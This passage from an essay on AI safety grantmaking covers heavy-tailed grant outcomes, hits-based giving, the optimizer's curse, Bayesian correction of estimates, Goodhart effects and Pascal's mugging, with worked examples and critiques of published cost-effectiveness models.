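Start-up investments appear to have an even heavier tail. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, studied 1,808 early investments made through AngelList, a platform where investors back start-ups. Of the investments that made money, 1% returned at least 22 times the stake, and the best returned more than 100 times. A lognormal curve fits the data well up to about ten times the stake, but then it falls too fast and makes a hundredfold return virtually impossible. A power law with an exponent of about 2.3 fits better. Under this power law, returns ten times as large are about 20 times as rare (10 to the power 1.3). The mean is finite, but not by much, because it would be infinite if they were only ten times as rare.

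*High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on returns data from Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in venture capital funds. The best funds, which returned more than five times their investors' money, made about 90% of those returns on about 20% of their deals. They also lost money on more of their deals than funds that returned two to five times. They stood out for the size of their big wins, which returned roughly 70 times the stake, compared with 20 times at average funds.

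Scientific research is a closer match for much AI safety work. In 1980, reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a project on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway and later shared a Nobel Prize for the result. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009) and test whether more patient funding leads to more breakthroughs.

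Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research funder, appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI typically funds a person for five years, lets them choose their projects, is lenient at the first review and gives anyone it drops two more years of funding. The study compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who still depended on NIH grants for specified projects. After weighting the groups to make them similar in past publications, funding and other respects, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI's support led to 39% more papers, 96% more papers among the most cited 1%, and 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than the scientist's least cited earlier one.

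On these figures, the scientists got more hits without a higher failure rate, although people often cite the result as evidence that getting more hits means accepting more failures. Flops grew only about as fast as total output, while hits per paper rose by about 40% (1.96 ÷ 1.39).

HHMI also didn't choose its scientists at random, and the science blog Nintil argues that they were so much stronger to begin with that no weighting could fully correct for it. Before their appointment they already averaged 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group, and over their whole careers the ratio was 2.7. That increase is much smaller than 96%, although whole-career totals include the early papers and so understate it. The direction of the effect is therefore more believable than its size.

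### How much a funder can predict

All of these figures describe outcomes, or researchers' later estimates of them, but a funder has to choose beforehand. 80,000 Hours gives the example of 1,000 people who each buy a lottery ticket. After the draw, one has a fortune and the others have nothing, but before it every ticket was worth the same, so skill in choosing tickets would have been useless.

Funders can predict a grant's impact better than chance, but far from perfectly. Suppose the log of a grant's impact is the sum of two independent parts that each follow a bell curve, one that a good funder can see in advance and one that is luck. Because the parts are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up to the total variance. If the total standard deviation is 2, the total variance is 4. If a funder can foresee a quarter of that variance, the predictable part has a variance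 of 1 and so a standard deviation of 1. The 2.5% of grants that turn out best will then do on average 21 times as much good as the mean grant, while the 2.5% that looked best in advance will do on average 6.7 times as much as the mean.

80,000 Hours reaches similar figures by judgement. In its larger datasets, the top 2.5% of programmes are at 8–20 times the mean, but it guesses that the true, forward-looking advantage is 3–10 times, and more likely near the low end. Including activities that can't be measured in advance, such as research and lobbying, might widen the spread by another factor of 2–10, though this is an impression not based on data.

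In the model above, about 81% of grants do less good than the funder expected. The funder's expectations are still correct on average because a few grants, through luck, do far more good than expected.

Measurement error also exaggerates the spread, because its variance is added to the real variance. Programmes at the top of a ranking are there partly because errors inflated their estimates. Ord's source estimated that insecticide-treated bednets avert 90 DALYs per $1,000, but by 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates implied about 6. Some of that fall came from donors using up the best opportunities, but 80,000 Hours attributes most of it to errors in the original estimate. Real differences can still be large after correction. Ord points out that if the best intervention were ten times worse than it looks and the worst ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150.

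None of these datasets includes AI safety grants, and nobody can observe how much risk such grants removed. Funders have a handful of successes, such as the training programme MATS, and their own reviews of past grants. It is still reasonable to infer that outcomes in AI safety are heavy-tailed, because they are in research and start-ups and because impact arguably depends on several factors multiplied together. There is much less reason to think that funders can predict which grants will be best, because they rarely get the feedback they would need to learn how.

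### Ranking grants by the mean

Two hypothetical proposals would each cost $200,000. The steady one extends a method that already works, and the speculative one tries something new. Outcomes for both are lognormally distributed, with a median of 0.01 basis points of risk removed. The last column shows the results if the speculative grant's median is half that.

| | Steady | Speculative | Speculative, half the median |
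|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of log impact | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Median (basis points) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Mean (basis points) | 0.011 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Chance of beating the steady grant | – | 50% | 37% |

When the medians are equal, a funder who compares typical outcomes sees no difference between the proposals, although the speculative grant's mean is 6.5 times the steady grant's. In the last column, the steady grant has twice the speculative grant's median and will do more good 63% of the time, but the speculative grant's mean is still more than three times as high.

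About three quarters of the speculative grant's mean comes from its best 10% of outcomes, which the funder will probably never see. If a hidden flaw in the idea meant that the grant achieved nothing in those cases, the mean in the last column would fall to 0.009 basis points and the steady grant would be better by both measures. A funder assessing a proposal like this should therefore spend most of its effort on checking whether a very large success is possible.

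Heavy tails also make some mistakes much worse than others. In the earlier lognormal example, with a standard deviation of 2 and a median of 1, the mean is 7.4 and the top 1% of grants average about 275. A funder that backs a worthless project loses the 7.4 units that an average grant would have produced with the same money. If it turns down a top-1% project in favour of an average one, it loses about 268 units, as much as it would by funding 36 worthless projects.

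This comparison assumes that grants can't do harm. Investors in a limited company can't lose more than they invested, but as a commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* points out, a grant can increase the chance of catastrophe. The ARM Fund, which pools donations for reducing AI risk, describes in *Our grantmaking process* how it tries to screen out such grants. Its managers worry most about work that speeds up AI progress and work that makes dangerous AI look safe. A funder that lowers its standards to avoid missing successes should still screen for these harms.

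### Backing every credible candidate

If missing a success is so damaging, it may seem best not to choose at all. *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (Othman, 2019) advises investors to back every credible deal at the seed stage, which is usually when a start-up first raises sizeable outside money. In its simulations of ten-year periods, fewer than 10% of investors did better than this strategy, even when they had some skill in picking.

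Part of this result holds even with an ordinary heavy tail. When the mean is finite, picking more start-ups at random changes the typical return per dollar but not the expected return. In Othman's 2020 data, the whole market beat 66% of randomly chosen ten-investment portfolios before fees, because ten picks usually include none of the biggest winners.

The stronger part depends on an infinite mean, which is what Othman found in 2019 for successful seed deals after about five years. When the mean is infinite, the largest success tends to grow faster than the number of investments. If returns ten times as large are only eight times as rare, making ten times as many investments typically multiplies the best result by about 13 and raises the average return by roughly 28%. An investor who overlooks even a few winners will eventually miss one that outweighs all the others, and will fall behind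 someone who bought everything. Othman says in Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019) that this holds whether 10% or 90% of the deals lose money.

This stronger argument fails for AI safety grants because their impact has a ceiling. If the probability of catastrophe is 10%, no grant can reduce it by more than 1,000 basis points, so the mean impact is finite. A funder who overlooks a random 5% of the successes therefore loses about 5% of the successes' total impact on average, which is tolerable if it lets the funder screen out most of the failures.

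The word "credible" also leaves out most of the difficulty, which is identifying good deals in advance. The 2019 study used it for deals that had already succeeded. Othman acknowledged in the interview that this offers no guidance for the future, and that a seed deal is often just two people with a slide deck and six months of part-time work. A grantmaker has the same problem with new applicants. On a fixed budget, each weak applicant it funds displaces a stronger one.

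There is still a good case for funding many candidates when a funder can't rank them, since more grants give a better chance of at least one great success. Splitting the same money a hundred ways doesn't lower the expected value as long as the smaller grants are big enough to be useful, and the funder saves the time it would have spent trying to rank the candidates.

### Cheap first grants

Funding many ideas becomes much more valuable when small grants can show which ones deserve large grants. Suppose that 5% of untested ideas would each do 100 units of good with $2 million in funding, and the rest would do nothing. With $10 million, a funder could fully fund five ideas and expect 5 × 0.05 × 100 = 25 units of good. It could instead give each idea $200,000 and pay the other $1.8 million only if the idea works. The average cost per idea would then be $200,000 + 0.05 × $1.8 million = $290,000,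 so the budget would cover about 34 ideas and the expected good would be about 172 units.

Real first grants are less informative. If half of the good ideas fail the first stage and a fifth of the worthless ones pass, the expected good falls to about 43 units. If the results are uninformative and the funder continues the same share of ideas at random, the expected good falls to 18 units, and the funder would do better to skip the first stage.

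Some AI safety funders use small grants in this way. The ARM Fund's managers were the first to fund Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, partly to find out whether such videos were useful, which other funders doubted. They now count the grant among their better ones. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) found that some opportunities appear only after a funder has shown that it will pay for work in a field, and called this "giving to learn".

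However, the first stage takes time, and in the fast scenario follow-up money may come too late. Exploratory grants also take a lot of staff time. A grantmaker who has to direct $30 million a year would need to make 150 grants of $200,000, or about three a week. The supply of small grants is also changing, because EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and starting a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team.

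Short first grants may also discourage the most ambitious proposals. Nintil discusses a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to fund many projects and stop the weak ones early, almost the opposite of HHMI's patience. The model assumes a fixed pool of projects, but researchers propose what they expect funders to support. Few will propose a five-year project to a funder known for stopping projects after one year. Small first grants therefore work best for questions a researcher can answer in months.

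### Hits-based giving and its critics

Coefficient Giving's policy of hits-based giving goes back to Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and his main evidence was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which is commonly said to have saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky also argued that philanthropists are well placed to take such risks because they don't need to make a profit or convince a wide audience.

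He acknowledged that famous successes are a biased sample, but replied that his examples didn't come from a huge pool, since the donors would already have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists before they made the gifts. This only partly answers the objection, because nobody can work out the average return without knowing how many similar grants failed.

A 2018 study by the research group Rethink Priorities, described in *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, shows why the average matters. It compared seven vaccine research programmes with the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity backed by strong evidence. Four of the seven were considerably less cost-effective than the charity. The best were about twice as cost-effective at a 60% vaccination rate, and up to 30 times as cost-effective if smallpox vaccination led to full eradication. A donor could reasonably have chosen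 the bednets. AI safety has no option with comparable evidence, so hits-based giving has fewer strong alternatives there.

Karnofsky's rules follow from the idea that the best opportunities look strange to most people. He doesn't require strong evidence, agreement among experts or a case that staff can fully explain in writing. He would also consider advice from friends, because the few people who share a funder's outlook may have the best ideas. He wants few people to make each decision, since compromises tend to be defensible but are rarely extraordinary.

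A voting rule can also filter out unusual ideas. The ARM Fund's managers score applications from −5 to +5 and approve those whose average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. If the threshold is 2.8, an application with scores of 5, 5 and −2 averages 2.7 and fails, while one with three scores of 3 passes. Because the scale stops at 5, a reviewer also can't show that they expect a hundred times the usual impact. But averaging gives some protection against funding a harmful project that one reviewer loves.

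These rules remove many of the checks that normally catch bad grants, and Karnofsky accepted a real risk of being overconfident and underinformed. His warning signs that a funder has slipped from a hits-based approach into arrogance include being certain of being right, dismissing other people's causes, jumping to conclusions from limited information, and thinking that good ends justify deception.

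A deeper objection is that a funder can use this reasoning to justify any grant. With 1,000 basis points of risk at stake, an applicant for $200,000 only has to claim one chance in 100,000 of eliminating all of it. The expected reduction is then 0.01 basis points, or 0.05 per $1 million, about the same return as grant C. No evidence could distinguish that chance from one in ten million, at which the grant would be worth a hundredth as much. And if the funder expects most of its grants to fail, it can dismiss every failure as expected.

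Defenders reply that hits-based giving requires specific reasons to expect a large success. An applicant should be able to explain what the project will produce, who will use it and how that could greatly reduce the risk. Saying the project is about AI safety isn't enough, because every competing applicant can say the same. Coefficient Giving's current policy is stricter on this than the 2016 essay. Staff don't fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like. They also forecast each grant's odds of success and track the results. The ARM Fund also prefers a concrete path to impact, but will fund a vaguer case if it seems good enough.

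Forecasts like these let a funder use failures as evidence about its estimates. If each grant has a 10% chance of being a hit, the chance of getting no hits in 30 independent grants is about 4%, so a funder with that record should conclude that its estimate was probably too high. If it had estimated a 1% chance, it would need about 315 grants without a hit for equally strong evidence. Few funders will ever make that many, so they have to judge grants with such low odds almost entirely on the proposed path to success.

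## Correcting high estimates for error and selection

Both the case for a long shot and the tie between grants A and B at 0.0725 basis points per $1 million depend on estimates. A funder who ranks proposals by their estimates will tend to choose ones whose estimates are too high, even if the estimators are honest and their errors average zero across all proposals. As in the health rankings, the top proposals rank highly partly because errors raised their estimates.

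### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Their simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options whose true value is zero. Each option's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so people who pick the option with the highest estimate overestimate its value by 0.85 on average.

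The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in quality, because the best one is then usually chosen despite the errors. With two equally good options and the same errors, the expected disappointment is 0.56, but it falls to 0.21 if one option is better by two standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced their original figures for this effect in a correction to the paper because the simulation was faulty, but the pattern held.

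Errors in grant estimates are usually multiplicative (an estimate might be three times too high), so a log scale suits them better than a linear one. One log10 unit is a factor of ten, and half a unit is a factor of about 3.2. Suppose the true returns of a funder's proposals have a standard deviation of 0.5 log10 units. The table shows how far the highest estimate typically exceeds the true return of the proposal it describes.

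| Proposals compared | Overestimate if errors are 0.5 | If errors are 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 3 | 2.0 times | 5.7 times |
| 10 | 3.5 times | 24 times |
| 100 | 7.7 times | 175 times |

The last figure comes from the spread of the estimates, which combines the real spread of 0.5 and the error of 1 to give √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.12 log10 units. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the middle, which here is 2.8 log10 units. Error makes up 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 80% of the variance, so it accounts for 80% of that distance, or 2.24 units, which is a factor of 175.

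Choosing the top proposal is still worthwhile, because even in this noisy case its true return is typically 3.6 times the median. But a funder who takes the estimate at face value will expect more than 600 times the median, and may pass over a solid grant whose estimate was good but lower.

### Adjusting towards a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The funder combines the estimate for each grant with a prior, meaning what it would believe about the grant before seeing the estimate. This correction, called shrinkage, moves each estimate towards what is typical of similar grants, and moves noisier estimates further. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the funder can pick the highest corrected value without expecting to be disappointed, however many proposals it compared.

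Holden Karnofsky applied the idea to charity in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), five years before his essay on hits-based giving. He argued against donors who multiply rough guesses and act on the product because they think it is as likely to be too low as too high. In one of his examples, a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second score more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate adjusts its rankings for beers with few reviews by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66. The same rule would give the new restaurant a score of (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

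A grant has no reviews to count, so the likely size of the error has to take their place. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the formula for Karnofsky. If the prior and the error both follow bell curves, then

corrected estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the estimate and e is the standard deviation of its error. The variance that remains after the correction is 1 ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

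Karnofsky used this formula to argue against cutting doubtful estimates by a fixed share, such as 90%, and acting on the result. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate of X has a standard error of X. The formula gives X ÷ (X² + 1), which is 0.5 for an estimate of 1 but only about 0.01 for an estimate of 100. A 90% cut would reduce the estimate of 100 to 10.

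This result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. A bell curve makes a value ten standard deviations out more than 10²¹ times less likely than a typical one, so it practically rules out enormous successes before anyone looks at the evidence. The LessWrong post *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity* objected on these grounds. Karnofsky answered that he agreed with its title, and that the chance of a vast gain neither disqualifies an opportunity nor shows that it is good. If the prior is a bell curve on a log scale instead, and the error is the same factor for every estimate, a larger claim gives a larger corrected value, though less than proportionally.

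Toby Ord, who compiled the health data discussed earlier, also replied to Karnofsky. He accepted the adjustment but pointed out that it changes how one calculates expected value, not the goal of maximising it. He thought the lognormal was a useful approximation but inaccurate at both ends, since some health programmes do harm and others save more money than they cost.

David Barry, another commenter, showed how much the typical charity's estimated cost per life saved depends on the width of the prior. He assumed that a charity estimated to save a life for $100 was at the threshold of the best 5%. The typical charity would then save a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities span four orders of magnitude, but for $260 if they span only one.

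If a funder's staff have already marked an estimate down because it looked too good to be true, shrinking it again for the same reason will make it too low.

Karnofsky and Amodei didn't want anyone to run the formula on real charities. They thought that a good judge's intuition draws on more information than a spreadsheet can hold, and that writing down numbers tempts people to believe them. A commenter, Jonah S, replied that intuition often fails to register differences of several orders of magnitude. His point seems to apply strongly to AI safety grants, because few people can intuitively grasp the difference between 0.02 and 0.2 basis points. An explicit correction is therefore worth making even with a rough prior.

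### Grants A and B after correction

Suppose a funder's prior is that the available grants reduce the risk of catastrophe by a median of 0.02 basis points per $1 million, with a standard deviation of 0.5 log10 units. The mean is then 0.039 basis points, so $1 billion of average grants would reduce the risk by 39 basis points, which is about 4% of the total if the risk is 10%. A funder who finds that implausible should change the prior.

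Grant B's group tests existing models, so the estimate for grant B might be off by a factor of about three, an error of 0.5. The estimate for grant A's untested idea could easily be off by a factor of ten, an error of 1.0.

| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, per $1 million | 0.0725 | 0.0725 |
| Error (log10 units) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Weight on the estimate | 20% | 50% |
| Corrected median | 0.026 | 0.038 |
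| Remaining standard deviation (log10 units) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Corrected mean | 0.044 | 0.053 |

Each grant's estimate lies 0.56 log10 units above the prior median of 0.02. For Grant A, the correction keeps a fifth of that distance, 0.11 units, so the corrected estimate is 1.3 times the median, or about 0.026. Grant B's estimate is as precise as the prior, so the correction keeps half the distance, and the corrected estimate is 1.9 times the median, or about 0.038.

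The means are higher than the medians because a lognormal distribution extends further above its median than below it. Grant A's true return is 0.072 at one standard deviation above the median on the log scale and 0.009 at one below. These average 0.041, well above the median of 0.026. Grant A has more remaining uncertainty, so its mean is 70% above its median, compared with 39% for grant B. A funder maximising expected value should compare the means, and on that comparison the correction favours B by about a fifth.

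Grant A would need an estimate of 0.185, two and a half times B's, to match B. It could also rank below grant C, the $100 million institute, whose estimate was 0.053. If C's error were 0.5, its corrected mean would be 0.045.

The order of A and B depends on the width of the prior. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the average grant would return about 0.0725, so neither estimate would move and the two grants would tie. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the average grant would return 0.28, so both estimates would move up. A's would move further because it is less reliable, putting A ahead by 0.143 to 0.095. The health data discussed earlier have a spread of about 0.74, but part of that is measurement error and the data cover many kinds of programme. A somewhat narrower prior is reasonable for AI safety, though it leaves little room below 0.7, where the grants tie.

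A funder with many past estimates can measure the width of the prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says that its author's paper and Smith and Winkler's both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a way to learn the prior from the estimates themselves. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.8 and repeated valuations of the same grant show an error standard deviation of 0.6, the true values have a standard deviation of √(0.8² − 0.6²), or about 0.53.

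### Errors with heavier tails than true values

The bell curve for errors leaves out blunders, such as a misplaced decimal point or a causal step that doesn't exist. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, worked out what happens when such errors are common enough and someone selects very hard. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In their model,

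estimate = V + X,

where V is the true value and X is the error. They ask for the average V among the cases whose estimate exceeds some threshold, as the threshold rises without limit.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) state the exact assumptions in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. V must have a finite mean and be independent of X. X must be "subexponential", which roughly means that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them nearly always accounts for the whole amount. V's tail must also be enough thinner than X's that, for some power p above 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) ÷ P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. Under these assumptions, the average true value of the selected cases falls back to the average of all cases.

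For example, suppose that true returns lie between 0 and 10 and average 1, and that one estimate in a hundred is 100 too high for reasons unrelated to the grant. Every proposal with an estimate above 50 then has this error, and those proposals return 1 on average, the same as proposals chosen at random. If instead one grant in a hundred were truly worth 100 and no error exceeded 10, every estimate above 50 would belong to a grant worth 100. The theorem also covers this case, since exchanging V and X shows that selection works when true values have the much heavier tail. Selection also works when errors have very thin tails, like those of a bell curve, and true values have no upper limit.

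*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical follow-up, classes both lognormal and power-law errors as subexponential. It also proves that selection never does worse than chance when errors are independent of true values. Moderate selection helps even in the bad case. In one worked example, the average true value rises as the selection threshold goes up, then falls back.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the corrected figures for A and B, because the error there multiplies V and so is larger in absolute terms for better grants. Taking logs makes the error additive. The logs of V and of the error both follow bell curves, so a higher estimate is always evidence of a better grant. This can fail if the log of the error has a heavy tail, as it might if a few estimates were wrong by a factor of a million.

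The weakest assumption is that error is independent of true value. One critic of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that an expert may judge ordinary proposals well but be unable to resist one written to manipulate the reader, and grant applicants have every reason to write persuasively. Departures from independence that look harmless can also limit what selection achieves. In one example from the discussion, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for values within one unit of the average and is zero for all others. The highest estimates then nearly all come from the middle group, so their average true value levels off at one unit above the overall average, however high the threshold. It would keep rising if the error had the same spread for every case. A funder who judged outstanding groups perfectly and misjudged only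 middling ones could therefore still rank middling groups at the top.

Thomas and Kwa advise people who evaluate AI-written research plans to make their errors thin-tailed, because nobody knows how heavy the tail of true values is. A funder can follow this advice by having a second person rebuild any extreme estimate from scratch before the grant goes ahead. This check is also useful because a spreadsheet error can be any size, even though true impact has a ceiling.

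### What drives published estimates

Cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety programmes are scarce, and the public ones don't measure impact in basis points of risk reduction. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models that measure it in "quality-adjusted research years". *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies these models to a fellowship, an undergraduate course, a university student group and research stipends. It presents the results as an aid to decisions and warns against treating them as final judgments.

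One influential assumption is that a scientist does ten times as much research as a PhD student. The defence in the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* is that few students become scientists and that the gap in citations is probably even larger. A reader replied that he couldn't find the tenfold factor in the published code, where every ability setting he checked was one.

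The weight given to a scientist relative to a PhD student can change which programme looks better. Suppose one programme produces two scientists and eight PhD students, while another produces fifteen PhD students for the same money. If a scientist counts as ten PhD students, the first programme scores 28 and the second scores 15. If a scientist counts as one, the first programme's score falls to 10, below the second's 15.

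Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, chose videos because the data are easy to get. They divide the following product by each channel's cost:

views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of the message.

Good channels score 150–300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote existing videos would buy about 8 minutes per dollar, before adjusting for quality.

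The last three factors are personal judgements. Normal values range from 0.1 to 100 for the audience and from 0.01 to 10 for fidelity, so these two could change a result by a factor of a million. The measured factors were also unreliable. Where creators sent no data, the model assumes that viewers watch 33% of each video. Michaël Trazzi, one of the creators, replied that the model's figure for his TikTok viewing minutes was wrong by an order of magnitude and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000. With his numbers, his score rose from 18 to 389.

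Abramovitch defended the higher cost because unpaid work takes time the creator could have spent on something else. Combining that cost with Trazzi's viewing data gives a score of about 130. Trazzi also wanted a combined quality weight of 1.0 instead of 0.1, which would multiply any of these scores by ten.

Counting minutes also favours long videos. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long one, but the model scores the second higher, at 240 million minutes against 200 million. When Michael Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok came first, with six times as many as the runner-up. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewing time is the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act.

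A funder needs an exchange rate to compare videos with student programmes. The blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI safety for one. In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the median of 50 usable responses was that an extra safety researcher is worth as much as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker, though Alexander warns that individual answers varied widely. A commenter involved in running the training programme MATS added that one more place there costs only about $20,000 to $25,000, although a place doesn't guarantee a researcher.

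### Checks before acting on an estimate

Averaging k independent estimates reduces the error from e to e ÷ √k. If four people valued grant A separately and their estimates averaged 0.0725, the error would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 and A would match B. But people who read the same application and know the same experts will share some mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four estimates would reduce the error only to 0.79, and a thousand only to 0.71.

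Nuño Sempere tested several ways of estimating the value of grants in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). Researchers valued the grants once by comparing pairs and once by arranging them in a tree around reference grants. A researcher's two 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. After an hour of discussion the participants mostly agreed, but Sempere regards this as only weak evidence of accuracy, since social pressure can also produce agreement. It is better to collect estimates before anyone discusses them. The exercise took roughly three to five hours per grant, which is little time for a $5 million grant.

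The disagreement between methods can be used to estimate their error. If two equally good methods typically differ by a factor of ten (one log10 unit) and their errors are independent, each has a typical error of about 0.7 log10 units (1 ÷ √2).

Someone should also redo the arithmetic behind the estimates. Sempere estimated how much existential risk the research group GovAI averts. He multiplied a 12% chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that it is built in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, and a rise from 50% to 55% in the chance that it goes well. The product is 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.00162, or 16 basis points, but he reports 8.1 because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. He then replaced the numbers with ranges and reports 52 basis points, but the ranges he gives imply about 5. Correcting both errors changes the second estimate from about six times the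 first to about a third of it.

A funder can find errors that checking the arithmetic would miss by asking what would have to be true for an estimate to be right. If the total risk is 1,000 basis points, a return of 0.0725 basis points per $1 million implies that about $14 billion would remove all of it. That is optimistic, since returns diminish, but it isn't absurd. An applicant who promises 10 basis points per $1 million is implying that $100 million would remove all the risk, and the funder should look for the mistake.

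The video scores are also easier to judge when converted into the number of researchers the videos would have to produce. At 200 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, $1 million buys 200 million minutes. To match the survey's $125,000 per researcher, the videos would have to produce eight researchers, or one for every 417,000 quality-adjusted hours of viewing. A funder can compare that with researchers' accounts of how they entered the field. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Robert Miles's videos, which he estimates cost about $1 million over ten years, or about $333,000 for each of the three. The true cost per researcher is lower if Miles also recruited people Abramovitch never met, and higher if some of the three would have joined the field anyway.

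## Deciding whether tiny probabilities should count in full

Even after correction for error, an estimate can depend on a very small chance. Grants A and B, for example, each remove roughly 0.05 basis points of risk per $1 million, so each $1 million has about one chance in 200,000 of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen. Multiplying that chance by the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy can give a huge number. A funder who acts on that number has to decide whether the same multiplication would still be right at one chance in a trillion.

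Fanaticism is the view that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain good. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit is committed to this view.

### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway. The money in it is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has such powers and will keep his word. His expected gain is

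10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

at a cost of one. Pascal finds no flaw in the arithmetic and gives up the wallet. If he had named a lower probability, the mugger could have promised more.

Pascal's best reply is that the probability should fall as the promise grows. If the chance of receiving N days is never more than c ÷ N, the expected gain never exceeds c days, whatever the mugger promises. Pascal could also suppose that some unknown power might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet, so that the two possibilities cancel. But both replies fail if the probabilities are slightly off. If Pascal's credence falls slightly more slowly than the promise grows, the mugger can still win by promising enough. And when payoffs have no limit, a tiny imbalance between the two possible rewards is enough to determine what Pascal should do.

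Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) replaces the mugger's magic with the threat of human extinction. A stranger in a pub says that a secret organisation is preparing a deadly disease, and that the brewery that makes a certain ale also develops vaccines and needs £2 to keep its electricity on. He asks another drinker to buy him a pint of that ale. A drinker who multiplies even a minute chance of preventing extinction by the value of humanity's whole future may have to agree. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, considers the reply that the £2 would do more good at an organisation that works on existential risk. That is a reason to refuse this mugger, but it relies on the same reasoning he uses, and applicants can present funders with more plausible versions of his argument.

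### The price of refusing

A general rule for refusing the mugger is hard to state. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket would give 10^50,000 years but works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

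Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unpleasant. A reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, implies that the whole series of swaps is worth making. A timid theory implies that, at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. A non-transitive theory implies that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

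Timidity has odd consequences, although it sounds like common sense. Suppose a timid person thinks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. The first option is then changed in steps, each of which multiplies the number saved by ten in 99% of the winning cases and saves one person fewer in the other 1%. Every step looks like a great improvement. After 1,000 steps, the option has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody, yet the timid person must consider it no better than the original.

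The most natural way to be timid is to cap value, so that extra lives count for less and less as the total nears the cap. The value of an act then depends on how much good exists elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas point out that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could count as trivial merely because much good had happened in remote galaxies long ago.

The trilemma is limited as a guide to action because people have to judge each swap by intuition, and nobody can picture the difference between 10^40,000 years and 10^40,001 years. Someone who distrusts the intuition that the last ticket is bad has as much reason to distrust the intuition that each swap is good.

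### A defence of fanaticism

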